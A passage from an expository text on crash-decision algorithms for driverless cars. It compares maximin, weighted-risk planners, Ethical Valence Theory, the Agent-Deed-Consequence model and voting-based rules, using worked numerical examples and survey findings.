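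The philosopher Derek Leben proposed the simplest such rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It applies maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best, to people's chances of surviving a crash. The paper builds on *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the American philosopher John Rawls thought people would use maximin if they had to choose the terms of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it.

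A blog post about the paper, Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), describes the algorithm's steps. The car estimates each person's chance of survival on each path, then takes the path whose lowest figure is highest. If two paths tie, the car sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If all their figures tie, it picks between them at random. Leben added these tie-breaking steps, which are not in Rawls.

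In the shared example, the chances of survival are:

| Path | Each of the two pedestrians | Passenger | Cyclist | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 1 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C: swerve into a barrier | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

The car therefore brakes in its lane. Path A has the most expected deaths of the three, 0.61, but it divides nearly all of that risk between two people, so nobody's chance of dying exceeds 0.30.

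The example in the blog post shows how much maximin can increase expected deaths. A car can slow down and hit four pedestrians, who would each have a 5% chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, which would leave its passenger with a 1% chance. Anyone who escapes the collision has a 99% chance. Under maximin, the car hits the pedestrians because the worst-off person then has a 5% chance of survival instead of 1%, but this raises expected deaths from 1.03 to 3.81. If the pedestrians had the 1% chance and the passenger had the 5% chance, the car would swerve, whereas a harm-minimising car would swerve in both cases.

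### What people would choose behind the veil

Leben's paper adopts Rawls's assumption that self-interested people behind the veil would choose maximin. But Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor used much the same thought experiment to defend minimizing total harm. The two arguments differ over whether people behind the veil may consider the odds. If they may, they face a 15% chance of dying on path A and a 12% chance on path B in the shared example, and it is hard to see why a self-interested person would prefer path A.

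Rawls argued that people behind the veil would guard against the worst position because they do not know the odds and that position could be intolerable. This is a reasonable way to choose a constitution, which shapes a whole life. It suits a crash less well, because the car has data on how many people are in each position and somebody may die on every path. Leben can reply that a thick veil should hide these numbers too, but he would then need a moral reason for hiding information that the car has and could use.

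Geoff Keeling also considered how a car should allocate risks when it must endanger somebody, and concluded in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that there is reason to reject Leben's answer. One serious difficulty is that maximin ignores how many people share the worst position. If the shared example had ten pedestrians instead of two, each with the same risks as before, path A would have 3.01 expected deaths and path C 0.90. Maximin would still choose path A, because the passenger's 0.40 risk at the barrier is higher than any one pedestrian's 0.30.

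According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben has two replies to the complaint that such results are counterintuitive. People who took the veil of ignorance seriously might find the results less strange, and any moral rule that a machine follows consistently will sometimes give results that people dislike. The second reply is true, but it doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, so it isn't an adequate defence of a rule that accepts two extra deaths to improve one person's chances slightly.

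Another objection is that maximin rewards people for being fragile, since the car protects whoever is most likely to die. In Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, a car following maximin steers at the one wearing a helmet, as it would under harm minimisation. Leben doubts that maximin would tempt people to take fewer precautions. He is probably right, but the rule is no fairer to the careful rider than harm minimisation is.

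*Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) offers a broader defence of maximin. It argues that moral intuitions evolved to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and that maximin promotes cooperation better than its rivals. But Leben describes moral dilemmas as non-cooperative contexts to which the theory must be extended. In the shared example, no path makes everyone safer, so a rule's success at promoting cooperation elsewhere is only indirect evidence that it is right for a crash.

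### How the Geisslinger planner calculates risk

Geisslinger and colleagues use maximin as one principle among five. Poszler, one of the three researchers, said in a Presseportal press release that relying on traditional ethical theories alone had led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. The team's planner therefore compares degrees of risk.

For each path, a neural network predicts where the other road users will be, as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely position. The planner uses this spread and the sizes of the road users to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment. It multiplies the probability by the expected harm, which comes from the curve fitted to American crash records:

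H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Δv is again the change in speed, c₀, c₁ and c_area are the fitted constants, and H is the probability of at least a serious injury. With invented values of 4 for c₀, 0.5 for c₁ and 0 for c_area, a change of 4 m/s gives a harm of 0.12 and a change of 8 m/s gives 0.50.

The risk that a car's path poses to a person is the highest value that the probability of a collision times its harm reaches at any moment. If the values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, the risk is 0.03. The researchers do not add the values because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. The drawback is that staying dangerously close to a cyclist for three seconds gets the same score as coming equally close for an instant.

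### Five principles in one formula

Geisslinger and colleagues do not set a value for the first principle, the maximum acceptable risk. They suggest today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand much more of driverless cars. The other four principles form the risk part of the cost function:

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
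|---|---|---|
| J_B | Lowest total risk | The average risk per person |
| J_E | Equal treatment | The average gap between two people's risks, over all pairs |
| J_M | Priority for the worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| J_R | Responsibility | A reduction for people who are responsible for the danger |

Each w is a weight. In the shared example, where only risk counts because every path exceeds the limit, equal weights give these results, leaving responsibility aside for now:

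| Path | Average risk | Average gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.153 | 0.198 | 0.351 |
| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 0.118 | 0.228 | 0.346 |
| C: swerve into a barrier | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.325 |

The car hits the barrier. Path C has a slightly higher average risk than path B but spreads it a little more evenly. Leben's rule chose path A and the plain sum chose path B, so the three designs each pick a different path in the same case.

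The maximin term has no influence here because it ignores probability. Someone could die on every path, so the greatest possible harm is 1 on all three. Leben's version uses each person's chance of survival instead. If a designer replaced J_M with the highest individual risk, the sums would be 0.651 for A, 0.796 for B and 0.725 for C, and the car would brake in its lane. The choice between a barrier and two pedestrians would then depend on how an engineer had coded Rawls's maximin rule.

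### Choosing the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues also leave the weights open. They want a social consensus, informed by user studies, to settle them, and accept that countries or even individuals may want different weights. Paulo and Kirchmair have since argued in a book that the public must decide whom cars should save, according to a review by Hölzer (2025), *Enter Technico*.

The car's choice depends heavily on the weights. If the weight on average risk is 1, the car in the shared example steers towards the cyclist when the equality weight is below about 0.26, hits the barrier when it is between 0.26 and 16.5, and brakes in its lane when it is higher. Few members of the public could say whether an equality weight of 0.2 or 0.3 better expressed their idea of fairness, even though the difference changes what the car does.

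Equal weights are not neutral either, because the terms use different scales. In ordinary traffic the average risk may be a few thousandths, while the greatest possible harm, which ignores probability, may be 0.5. The maximin term raises that harm to the exponent γ to shrink it. The term stays at 0.5 and dominates the others if γ is 1, but falls to about 0.001 if γ is 10. Although γ looks like a technical setting, it therefore acts as another moral weight on the greatest possible harm.

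The equality term can also make the planner increase one person's risk without reducing anyone else's. Suppose one path gives Anna a risk of 0.01 and Ben a risk of 0.05, while another gives both of them 0.05. With equal weights on average risk and on the difference in risk, the unequal path scores 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 and the equal path scores 0.05 + 0 = 0.05. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both, the car takes the equal path because its score is lower, which makes Anna's risk five times higher and does nothing for Ben. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can happen with any number of people whenever the equality weight is more than half the weight on average risk, so a designer can prevent it by keeping the equality weight below that limit. With an equality weight of 0.4, for instance, the planner still chooses the barrier in the shared example.

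Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised how the planner uses established ethical principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, their criticism is that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. This happens in the case of Anna and Ben, where lowest total risk favours one path and equal treatment favours the other. People also weigh competing principles, so conflict alone is no reason to reject a mixture. But the designer has to justify the weights, and can't do so by appealing to the individual principles.

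### Who is responsible for the danger

The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk to people who helped create the danger. Each person gets a value r, from 0 for no responsibility to just under 1, and the planner reduces that person's contribution to the average risk more as r increases. Geisslinger and colleagues never allow a value of 1, because the person's risk would then not count at all.

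The planner bases responsibility on three factors. It checks for broken traffic rules by working out the area a road user could legally reach, and a collision outside that area counts as that road user's responsibility. People in motor vehicles also get a small amount of responsibility however well they drive, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. A road user with more room to avoid a crash, such as the rear driver in a rear-end collision, bears more responsibility for it.

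The pedestrians in the shared example crossed against the signal, so they would get a value above 0. If the reduction is averaged over the four people, as the risk is, the car brakes in its lane instead of choosing the barrier once the pedestrians' value exceeds about 0.21. If the passenger gets a value of 0.1 for travelling by car, that threshold rises to about 0.28. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the right reduction for each violation needs further research, so designers don't yet have a basis for choosing a value above or below these thresholds.

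Experts disagree about who is responsible. In *All things equal*, a qualitative study of how autonomous vehicle experts reason about trolley problems, ten participants asked who bore the most responsibility or risk, and some of them held rule-breakers responsible. Eight refused to change their answer to another case because the car's occupant had chosen to accept the risk of travelling and the person beside the road had not. One applied this reasoning even to children in the car, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them.

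A planner also cannot detect why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that a careless pedestrian differs from one who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. They still want to include responsibility, partly to deter people from stepping in front of driverless cars because they assume the cars will always stop. That aim is sensible in everyday traffic, but giving a rule-breaker's safety much less weight in a dilemma is harder to defend, because it could add a large risk of death to an offence that would otherwise bring a small fine.

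### Testing the planner in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not consider risk at all.

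Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk compared with the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner left the car with similar or slightly higher risk and other road users with much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced more risk than the car, because a crash hurts them more.

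However, the evaluation used the same risk model as the ethical planner, so the planner was likely to do well. The crashes in the simulations are a better check, though the harm figures still come from the model. In those crashes, the ethical planner's advantage was smaller, and total harm to people outside the car was about the same as with the selfish planner. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The test shows that a planner can redistribute estimated risk in the intended direction, but it gives only weak evidence that fewer people outside the car would get hurt.

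The estimates are also uncertain. The model accounts for errors in predicting other people's movements but not for errors in detecting them. Tolksdorf and colleagues, who used the same prediction network, found that it often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments ahead. They replaced those predictions with a simpler calculation. In a close case, a small error can change the decision. If the passenger's risk at the barrier in the shared example were 0.43 instead of 0.40, the equal-weight formula would send the car towards the cyclist.

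### Seeing risk from the other side

Geisslinger's planner calculates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that two parties to a possible collision can face different risks, because one may suffer more harm or know less about what the other will do. For example, when a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the move may be safe by the car's estimate but alarming to the other driver.

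They say that the earlier planner accounts for neither the difference in harm nor the difference in knowledge. The criticism about harm is too harsh, since Geisslinger's formula gives the lighter party a larger change in speed and treats people outside vehicles separately. The criticism about knowledge is fair, because a car that treats its own plan as certain may fail to account for other road users not knowing that plan.

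The planner developed by Tolksdorf and colleagues estimates the risk to other road users by assuming that they expect the car to follow roughly its planned path, with a spread for their uncertainty about it. No good model of that uncertainty exists yet, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high. In one merging scenario, a car that accounted for everybody's risk accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low. When uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind the next vehicle. Across the merging scenarios, this car was faster on average at low uncertainty than one that accounted only for its own risk, covering 94.2 metres compared with 92.6, but slower at high uncertainty, covering 91.6 metres.

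Across all the simulations, the collective car lowered other people's risk by more than it raised its own. However, 547 of the 683 scenarios were T-junctions, so this result may not apply well to other kinds of road. The researchers also had to simplify how crash severity differs between the two sides, and they expect a better model to show larger differences in risk.

The collective planner's cost function gives the car's risk and the others' risk equal weight, but has no term for how unevenly the risk is spread, which concerned Leben and Geisslinger. If the probabilities in the shared example are used as the risks, the collective car therefore swerves towards the cyclist, as does a car with its ethical knob set to impartial. Tolksdorf and colleagues improve the estimate of each person's risk, but a designer who wants to keep the cyclist from bearing nearly all the risk still needs an equality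 term, maximin or a constraint.

### How people distribute risk

Survey experiments offer some evidence about which of these rules the public would accept. Krügel's doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes three American studies with 1,011 participants in total. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would sacrifice one person to save five. When the five had a 1% chance of getting out of the way, the figure was 91%. It fell gradually as their chances improved, reaching 49% when they had an 80% chance of survival.

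At that point, each option has one expected death, because five people each face a 20% chance of dying and one person faces certain death. People who add up harm would find a tie and could be expected to split evenly. Under maximin, the trolley would go towards the five whenever each of them faced a lower risk of death than the one, but no version produced a clear majority for that. Participants answered almost identically when an empty driverless car had to endanger either five road workers or one, with accident probabilities of 1% or less.

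In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other road users. Participants could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The closer it was to one road user, the more likely it was to hit them, and any crash would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

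When one of the neighbouring cars had more passengers, people moved the driverless car away from the middle, towards the other car. Each extra passenger shifted the average position by about two steps, whether the driverless car was empty or the participants imagined themselves inside it. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly said that the middle was safest for the driverless car, so most participants probably understood that they were accepting extra risk for themselves.

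This result also counts against maximin. Staying in the middle keeps the highest individual risk as low as possible, since moving towards the emptier car puts its lone passenger in more danger than anyone in the fuller car. Participants accepted that inequality to reduce expected deaths. However, the shift was small, so they may have cared about both the total risk and the risk to the individual, which Geisslinger's formula also combines. The experiment was not designed to separate these two concerns.

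*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences were strikingly similar across countries. The vast majority in every country weighed a crash's severity as well as its probability, and the conflict between what people approve of and what they want from their own car disappeared. The risks were still hypothetical, although the researchers had suggested after the German survey that future participants should lose real money when "their" car crashed.

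Both planners and the public therefore give vulnerable road users extra protection, but apparently only because of their vulnerability. The German participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, though the difference was not statistically significant. The larger study found no extra protection for cyclists beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify. A planner with a good harm model already gives cyclists that much protection, because the same collision poses a higher risk to a cyclist than to someone in a car.

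The risk-sharing planners differ most from the Moral Machine's results on age and social status, which the planners deliberately leave out. On status, Bigman and Gray found that most people choose equal treatment when they can, which suggests that the planners are closer to considered opinion than the Moral Machine's results are. The conflict over age is more serious. Leben notes that a designer could add expected years of healthy life to maximin, but the car would then need personal data about everyone on the street, perhaps from devices that people had to carry. Krügel and Uhl told participants how many people were in each vehicle but not how old they were, so their surveys did not test whether the preference for the young persists when a car is only shifting small risks.

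## Ranking the claims of the people at risk

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) presents Ethical Valence Theory, which starts from the idea that everyone near a driverless car has a claim on how it behaves. When the car cannot satisfy every claim, it responds to the strongest. The theory lets designers include features such as age and social status if the public thinks they should count, whereas Leben and Geisslinger keep these features out of their basic designs.

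The researchers wanted a middle way between moral theory and opinion surveys. A car that follows only a moral theory may act in ways people won't accept, while one that copies people's preferences also copies their prejudices. Evans's doctoral thesis, *The Implementation of Ethical Decision Procedures in Autonomous Systems*, argues that neither approach can strike the right balance alone.

### Claims, valences and profiles

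The worse a crash would hurt a person, the stronger their claim to safety. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to protect people like them. A moral profile is a rule for weighing the passengers against everyone outside the car.

The car normally has three duties: to keep its passengers out of danger, to keep other people out of danger, and to obey traffic law. It ranks the claims of the people at risk only in a dilemma, when every available action breaks at least one of these duties. Avoiding harm to people then takes priority over obeying traffic law.

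The planner then estimates harm:

harm = c × Δv, where c = 1 / (1 − P)

Δv is again the change in speed, and P is the probability of a serious injury at that Δv. If P is 10%, c is 1.11, and if P is 50%, c is 2. The planner also allows for steering errors. In the researchers' example, an action usually has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of turning into each of the neighbouring actions. A crash counts as severe above a fixed Δv, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s for people in a car that crashes head-on.

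For the valences, Evans and colleagues give a sample table based on age and type of road user:

| Rank | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian aged 18 or under |
| B | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
| C | Vehicle passenger aged 18 or under |
| D | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| E | Adult pedestrian |
| F | Adult vehicle passenger |

A group with more high-ranking members takes precedence over one with fewer, so a car carrying a C and a D outranks one carrying a C and an F.

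The researchers describe two sample profiles. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to its passengers is severe. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe.

### The same street at two speeds

In the researchers' worked example, a driverless car carries one young passenger and two adults. It can swerve left into another car carrying a young passenger and an old one, go straight and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian's claim ranks first, the claims of the people in the other car second, and those of the driverless car's own passengers last.

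At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the expected harms are:

| Action | Own passengers | Pedestrian | People in the other car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 1.57 | 15.12 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 | 1.68 |
| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | 0 |

The model assumes that hitting a pedestrian does not slow the car, so the collision does not harm the passengers. Their 2.46 comes entirely from the chance that the car misses the pedestrian and hits something else. The figure is 10% of the harm from hitting the other car (8.77) plus 10% of the harm from hitting the wall (15.80).

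The altruistic car hits the pedestrian because hitting the wall would change its passengers' speed by 14.2 m/s. That is far above the threshold for a severe crash, so the profile switches to protecting the passengers. The egoistic car hits the wall because every alternative would severely injure someone who ranks above its passengers.

At 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), neither the wall crash nor the pedestrian crash is severe, so the choices reverse, and the altruistic car hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. Evans and colleagues defend a limit on altruism, arguing that passengers may accept some injury to protect others, but not death or a disabling injury. This limit is reasonable and could reassure buyers who fear that their car might sacrifice them. But a passenger who chose "altruism" would probably not expect the car to hit a child at 54 km/h to avoid a wall.

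The limit also makes the altruistic car's behaviour change abruptly. It would accept a crash into the wall at 7.7 m/s, but at 7.8 m/s it would hit the child instead. The harm estimates are too rough to support such a precise threshold. Dividing the published harms at 15 m/s by the changes in speed gives a c of about 1.11 for both the pedestrian and the passengers who hit the wall, even though a car body and seat belts protect the passengers. The researchers acknowledge that c is an approximation, because public crash databases lack the necessary detail.

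### Valences in the shared example

The sample table has no row for cyclists and doesn't account for traffic signals, so the ranking in the shared example is invented. Suppose the public ranks the cyclist first, the two pedestrians second and the passenger last, putting the cyclist first for being vulnerable and riding lawfully. Suppose also that a risk counts as severe if the chance of death is at least 10%.

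The altruistic car rules out path C, where its passenger faces a 40% risk. It then picks path A over path B because path A is safer for the cyclist, and brakes in its lane. The egoistic car rules out path A because of the pedestrians and path B because of the cyclist. Only path C remains, so it drives its passenger into the barrier.

Other orders give other results:

| Valence order, highest first | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
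|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, pedestrians, passenger | A: brake in lane | C: barrier |
| Pedestrians, cyclist, passenger | B: cyclist | C: barrier |
| Cyclist, passenger, pedestrians | A: brake in lane | A: brake in lane |
| Pedestrians, passenger, cyclist | B: cyclist | B: cyclist |

Whether the altruistic car hits the cyclist or the pedestrians depends only on which of them ranks higher. If all four people are adults and the cyclist counts as a pedestrian, the sample table ranks the pedestrians higher because there are two of them, so the car swerves towards the cyclist.

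The altruistic car also ignores everyone except its passenger and the person at the top of the order. If the cyclist ranked first, the car would brake in its lane whether two or ten pedestrians were ahead. This is partly because the theory draws on contractualism, a view associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a principle is judged by what it means for each person individually. Evans and colleagues adopt that restriction so that the car does not add up many people's claims and weigh the total against one person's. However, their rule for ranking groups does take the number of people into account when two groups contain similar people.

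### Who fills in the table

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes itself as a "what if" study and says its sample profiles are not prescriptions. It aims to give regulators a method that can accommodate many moral positions, without choosing the right one. A country could change the ranks, and a designer who thinks age should not count could leave it out. If everybody had the same rank, the car would often decide by the severity of the harm and protect whoever stood to be hurt most, much as it would under Leben's maximin rule.

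The method is therefore flexible, but before a car can use it, someone has to fill in the table and so decide whose life weighs more. The sample table shows how easily a designer's own judgement can enter. Evans and colleagues base it on studies, including the Moral Machine experiment, that suggest Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. But Moral Machine visitors were less willing to spare elderly people than other adults, while the table ranks elderly pedestrians second, so someone decided that frailty should outweigh the public's preference for younger people.

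That decision may be good, but it risks counting frailty twice, because frailty already strengthens an elderly person's claim. The researchers warn designers to be clear about whether age affects a person's claim or their valence.

They also admit that the theory "quite clearly discriminates" between road users, and ask what should happen if survey data threatens civil rights. The German code's ban on distinctions by personal features would rule out their sample table. They suggest that a table based only on types of road user, such as pedestrians and cyclists, might comply. Such a table would leave the public much less to decide.

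The structure also favours some moral views over others. Both sample profiles protect one party at a time, so neither can represent the view that a car should minimise total harm. A regulator who held that view would have to write a new profile.

### From ranks to weights

Three years later, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) revised the theory in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. The title refers to the machine, since they argue that computers process symbols without understanding them and so cannot make moral decisions. They illustrate this with an imaginary coffee machine that gives free coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no opinion about age or gender, but people would rightly call the result discrimination, and its designers are responsible for it.

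Evans and colleagues distinguish structural ethics, which covers matters such as transparency and privacy, from tactical ethics, which covers what the machine does when people's claims conflict. Ethical Valence Theory belongs to tactical ethics. In the new version of the theory, a valence is a weight on a person's claim instead of a rank. They say this weight should reflect factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, not popularity.

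In a dilemma, the designer can now choose among three families of rules:

- The contractarian rule keeps the car within traffic law, protects people who were not involved, and then minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger limit. If that is impossible, the valences decide who most needs protection.
- The utilitarian rule multiplies each person's expected harm by their weight and minimises the sum.
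- The egalitarian rule also multiplies each harm by a measure of disparity, to discourage the car from targeting one person to save the others.

This addresses the complaint that the theory could not express harm minimisation, but small changes in the weights can change who is hit. In the shared example, the utilitarian rule switches from hitting the cyclist to hitting the barrier once the cyclist's weight rises from 1 to about 1.07. The contractarian rule leads to path A if leaving the lane counts as a breach of traffic law.

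Evans and colleagues suggest setting the weights by having experts agree on the right answers in a set of standard cases, then looking for weights that produce those answers. This is more practical than asking people to name a number for each weight. It also means the experts who pick the cases and answers largely determine the weights.

More importantly, valences now affect ordinary driving. The planner incurs a penalty for getting close to other road users, and a larger one for people with stronger claims, so it slows down near them or leaves them more room. This is a sensible way to protect cyclists. But if the weights included age or status, the car would discriminate on every trip, not only in rare crashes, by passing some people more closely than others.

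### Judging the driver, the act and the result

The Agent-Deed-Consequence model is based on how people judge behaviour and does not rank potential victims. It treats a moral judgement as a combination of three separate assessments: the agent's character and intentions, whether the deed follows the rules, and the consequences. These correspond to virtue, duty-based and outcome-based ethics, respectively.

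*Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University, proposes building the model into driverless cars. In an example NC State quotes, five terrorists in a car exploit its programming to kill a pedestrian. A rule that counts only lives would protect the terrorists. The example shows that intentions can matter, but a car has no way to detect them.

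In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) tested the model on everyday driving. They surveyed professional philosophers, mostly in North America, who had at least a master's degree in philosophy. They analysed 274 responses after excluding 32 people who gave the same answer throughout. Each participant read two short stories about human drivers. In one, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run and meets a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man is taking a cat to the vet. Each story had eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), and participants rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

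All three components affected the ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each one explained:

| Component | Both stories | School run only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: the driver's character | 5.1% | 15% |
| Deed: obeying the traffic rule | 9.8% | 12% |
| Consequence: the result | 3.8% | 4% |

Pflanzer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the school run alone because the model explained almost none of the variation in scores for the cat story. The results may not extend far, since half of the test material did not work. Good drivers who obeyed the rule averaged 7.8. Good drivers who broke it and bad drivers who obeyed it both averaged about 4.6, so neither being a good driver nor obeying the rule made up for the lack of the other.

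The philosophers' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to their ratings. Dubljević was enthusiastic about this result, saying in AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, "That means we can generalize the findings."

*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, suggests that this was premature. The team gave slightly adapted versions of the stories to 457 ethicists, about half of whom read them while the others watched animated clips. Good drivers scored 2.4 points higher than bad ones overall. But obeying the traffic rule, which had the largest effect in the first study's main analysis, had no significant effect overall. Drivers who obeyed it scored 1.7 points higher among ethicists who watched the clips, but 1.4 points lower among those who read the text.

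The researchers have no compelling explanation for this reversal. In a second experiment, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen. All three components had the expected effects, and character again had by far the strongest. The ethicists, like the philosophers before them, gave similar ratings whichever moral theory they preferred. This agreement was more consistent than the effect of rules, but it concerns minor incidents, where the theories differ little.

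For these ratings, participants judged one driver's conduct on a scale, whereas Moral Machine respondents chose who would die. Participants could also take account of character and mitigating circumstances, which the Moral Machine left out. But their answers cannot be used to fill in a valence table, because the ratings do not compare the people at risk. The stories also gave the actual result, while a planner has only probabilities to work from, and people tend to judge a driver more harshly after an unlucky accident.

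Pflanzer and colleagues suggest giving each component a value from 0 to 1 and a weight. In the shared example, the agent component makes no difference if it describes the car, because the same car takes all three paths. Suppose the deed scores 1 if the car stays in its lane and 0 if it leaves, and the consequence score is 1 minus the expected deaths. The consequence scores are 0.39 for path A, 0.53 for B and 0.50 for C. With equal weights, the car brakes in its lane. It would leave the lane only if consequences weighed more than seven times as much as the deed.

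Character had the most consistent effect in these studies, but it is the hardest component to build into a car. Cecchini and colleagues propose using driving style, such as gentle braking or courtesy at junctions, as a substitute. That could make cars more pleasant to share a road with, but it is unlikely to matter to people as much as whether a parent is abusive, the kind of contrast that produced the large effects.

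### Choosing the attributes

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, think the Agent-Deed-Consequence model is too coarse because it does not specify what to assess within each component. They also object that the Moral Machine cannot show why people spare children. Respondents may have thought that children were less able to get out of the way, or that everyone deserves a chance to live a certain number of years.

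Their alternative, augmented utilitarianism, scores each outcome as a weighted sum of attributes that society can revise:

U = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the score for an attribute, such as physical harm or legality, and wᵢ is its weight. To find out which attributes belong in the sum, the researchers asked 100 people, all under 35 and recruited on campus, to rate the relevance of each one from 1 to 5 in critical and everyday situations:

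| Attribute | Critical | Everyday |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Avoiding damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Social status came last in both situations, in line with Bigman and Gray's finding that most people would ignore it. The differences between the columns suggest that a car may need different weights in an emergency. However, the relevance ratings are not themselves weights, because they do not show how much legality a participant would give up to prevent an injury.

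The labels can also hide a ranking of people. Participants mostly explained psychological harm in terms of family, reasoning that the death of a parent would cause more grief than the death of someone without children. A car that used this attribute would protect parents at the expense of childless people, even though nobody had explicitly ranked parents higher. Gros and colleagues leave it to legislators to decide which attributes a car may use.

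### Limiting what the car may decide

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the value conflicts that a car may settle on its own. Engineers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which a car can drive safely. The paper adds a value-aligned operational design domain, which specifies which goals the car may trade off, under what conditions, and who takes over when those conditions end.

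In their example, a car on a highway may choose how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time. If the car is at least 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it must ask the driver what to do. Priorities can also change with the trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by the same researchers, suggests that punctuality may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but less on a leisure trip.

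This suits decisions slow enough for a person to answer. In the shared example, nobody could take over before the crash. For such cases, Rakow and colleagues have the car carry out a fallback manoeuvre if no answer arrives in time, so a designer would still have to choose in advance among the cyclist, the pedestrians and the passenger.

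## Learning a decision rule from votes

Designers who do not want to choose among the cyclist, the pedestrians and the passenger could let the public decide. A crash leaves no time for a vote, so people have to vote beforehand. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used data from the Moral Machine to build a system that learns how each person would vote and combines everyone's preferences into one set of weights for the car to use. They meant it as a last resort, for dilemmas that the car cannot technically avoid and the law does not settle.

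### From choices to weights

The system works in four steps:

1. People choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Software uses each person's choices to estimate their preference vector, a list of weights showing how much each feature of an outcome matters to them.
3. The designers average all the preference vectors.
4. In a dilemma, the car scores every option with the average vector and takes the one with the highest score.

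The Moral Machine data describes each outcome by 22 features: how many of each of the 20 characters it involves, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The researchers added the total number of characters as a 23rd. An outcome's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. For an outcome x and a voter with preference vector β, this sum is β·x.

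People do not always choose consistently, so the model adds some random noise to each score. The probability that a voter chooses outcome x over outcome z is then:

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of 2 gives 98%. Statisticians call this a probit model. The software looks for the vector that makes the voter's actual answers most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood:

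L(β) = Σ log Φ(β·xⱼ − β·zⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the outcome the voter chose in comparison j, and zⱼ is the one they rejected. Suppose the number of deaths were the only feature, and a voter chose the outcome with one fewer death in 84 out of 100 comparisons. The best weight for a death would be about −1, because Φ(1) is 0.84. A voter who chose it 69 times would get a weight of about −0.5.

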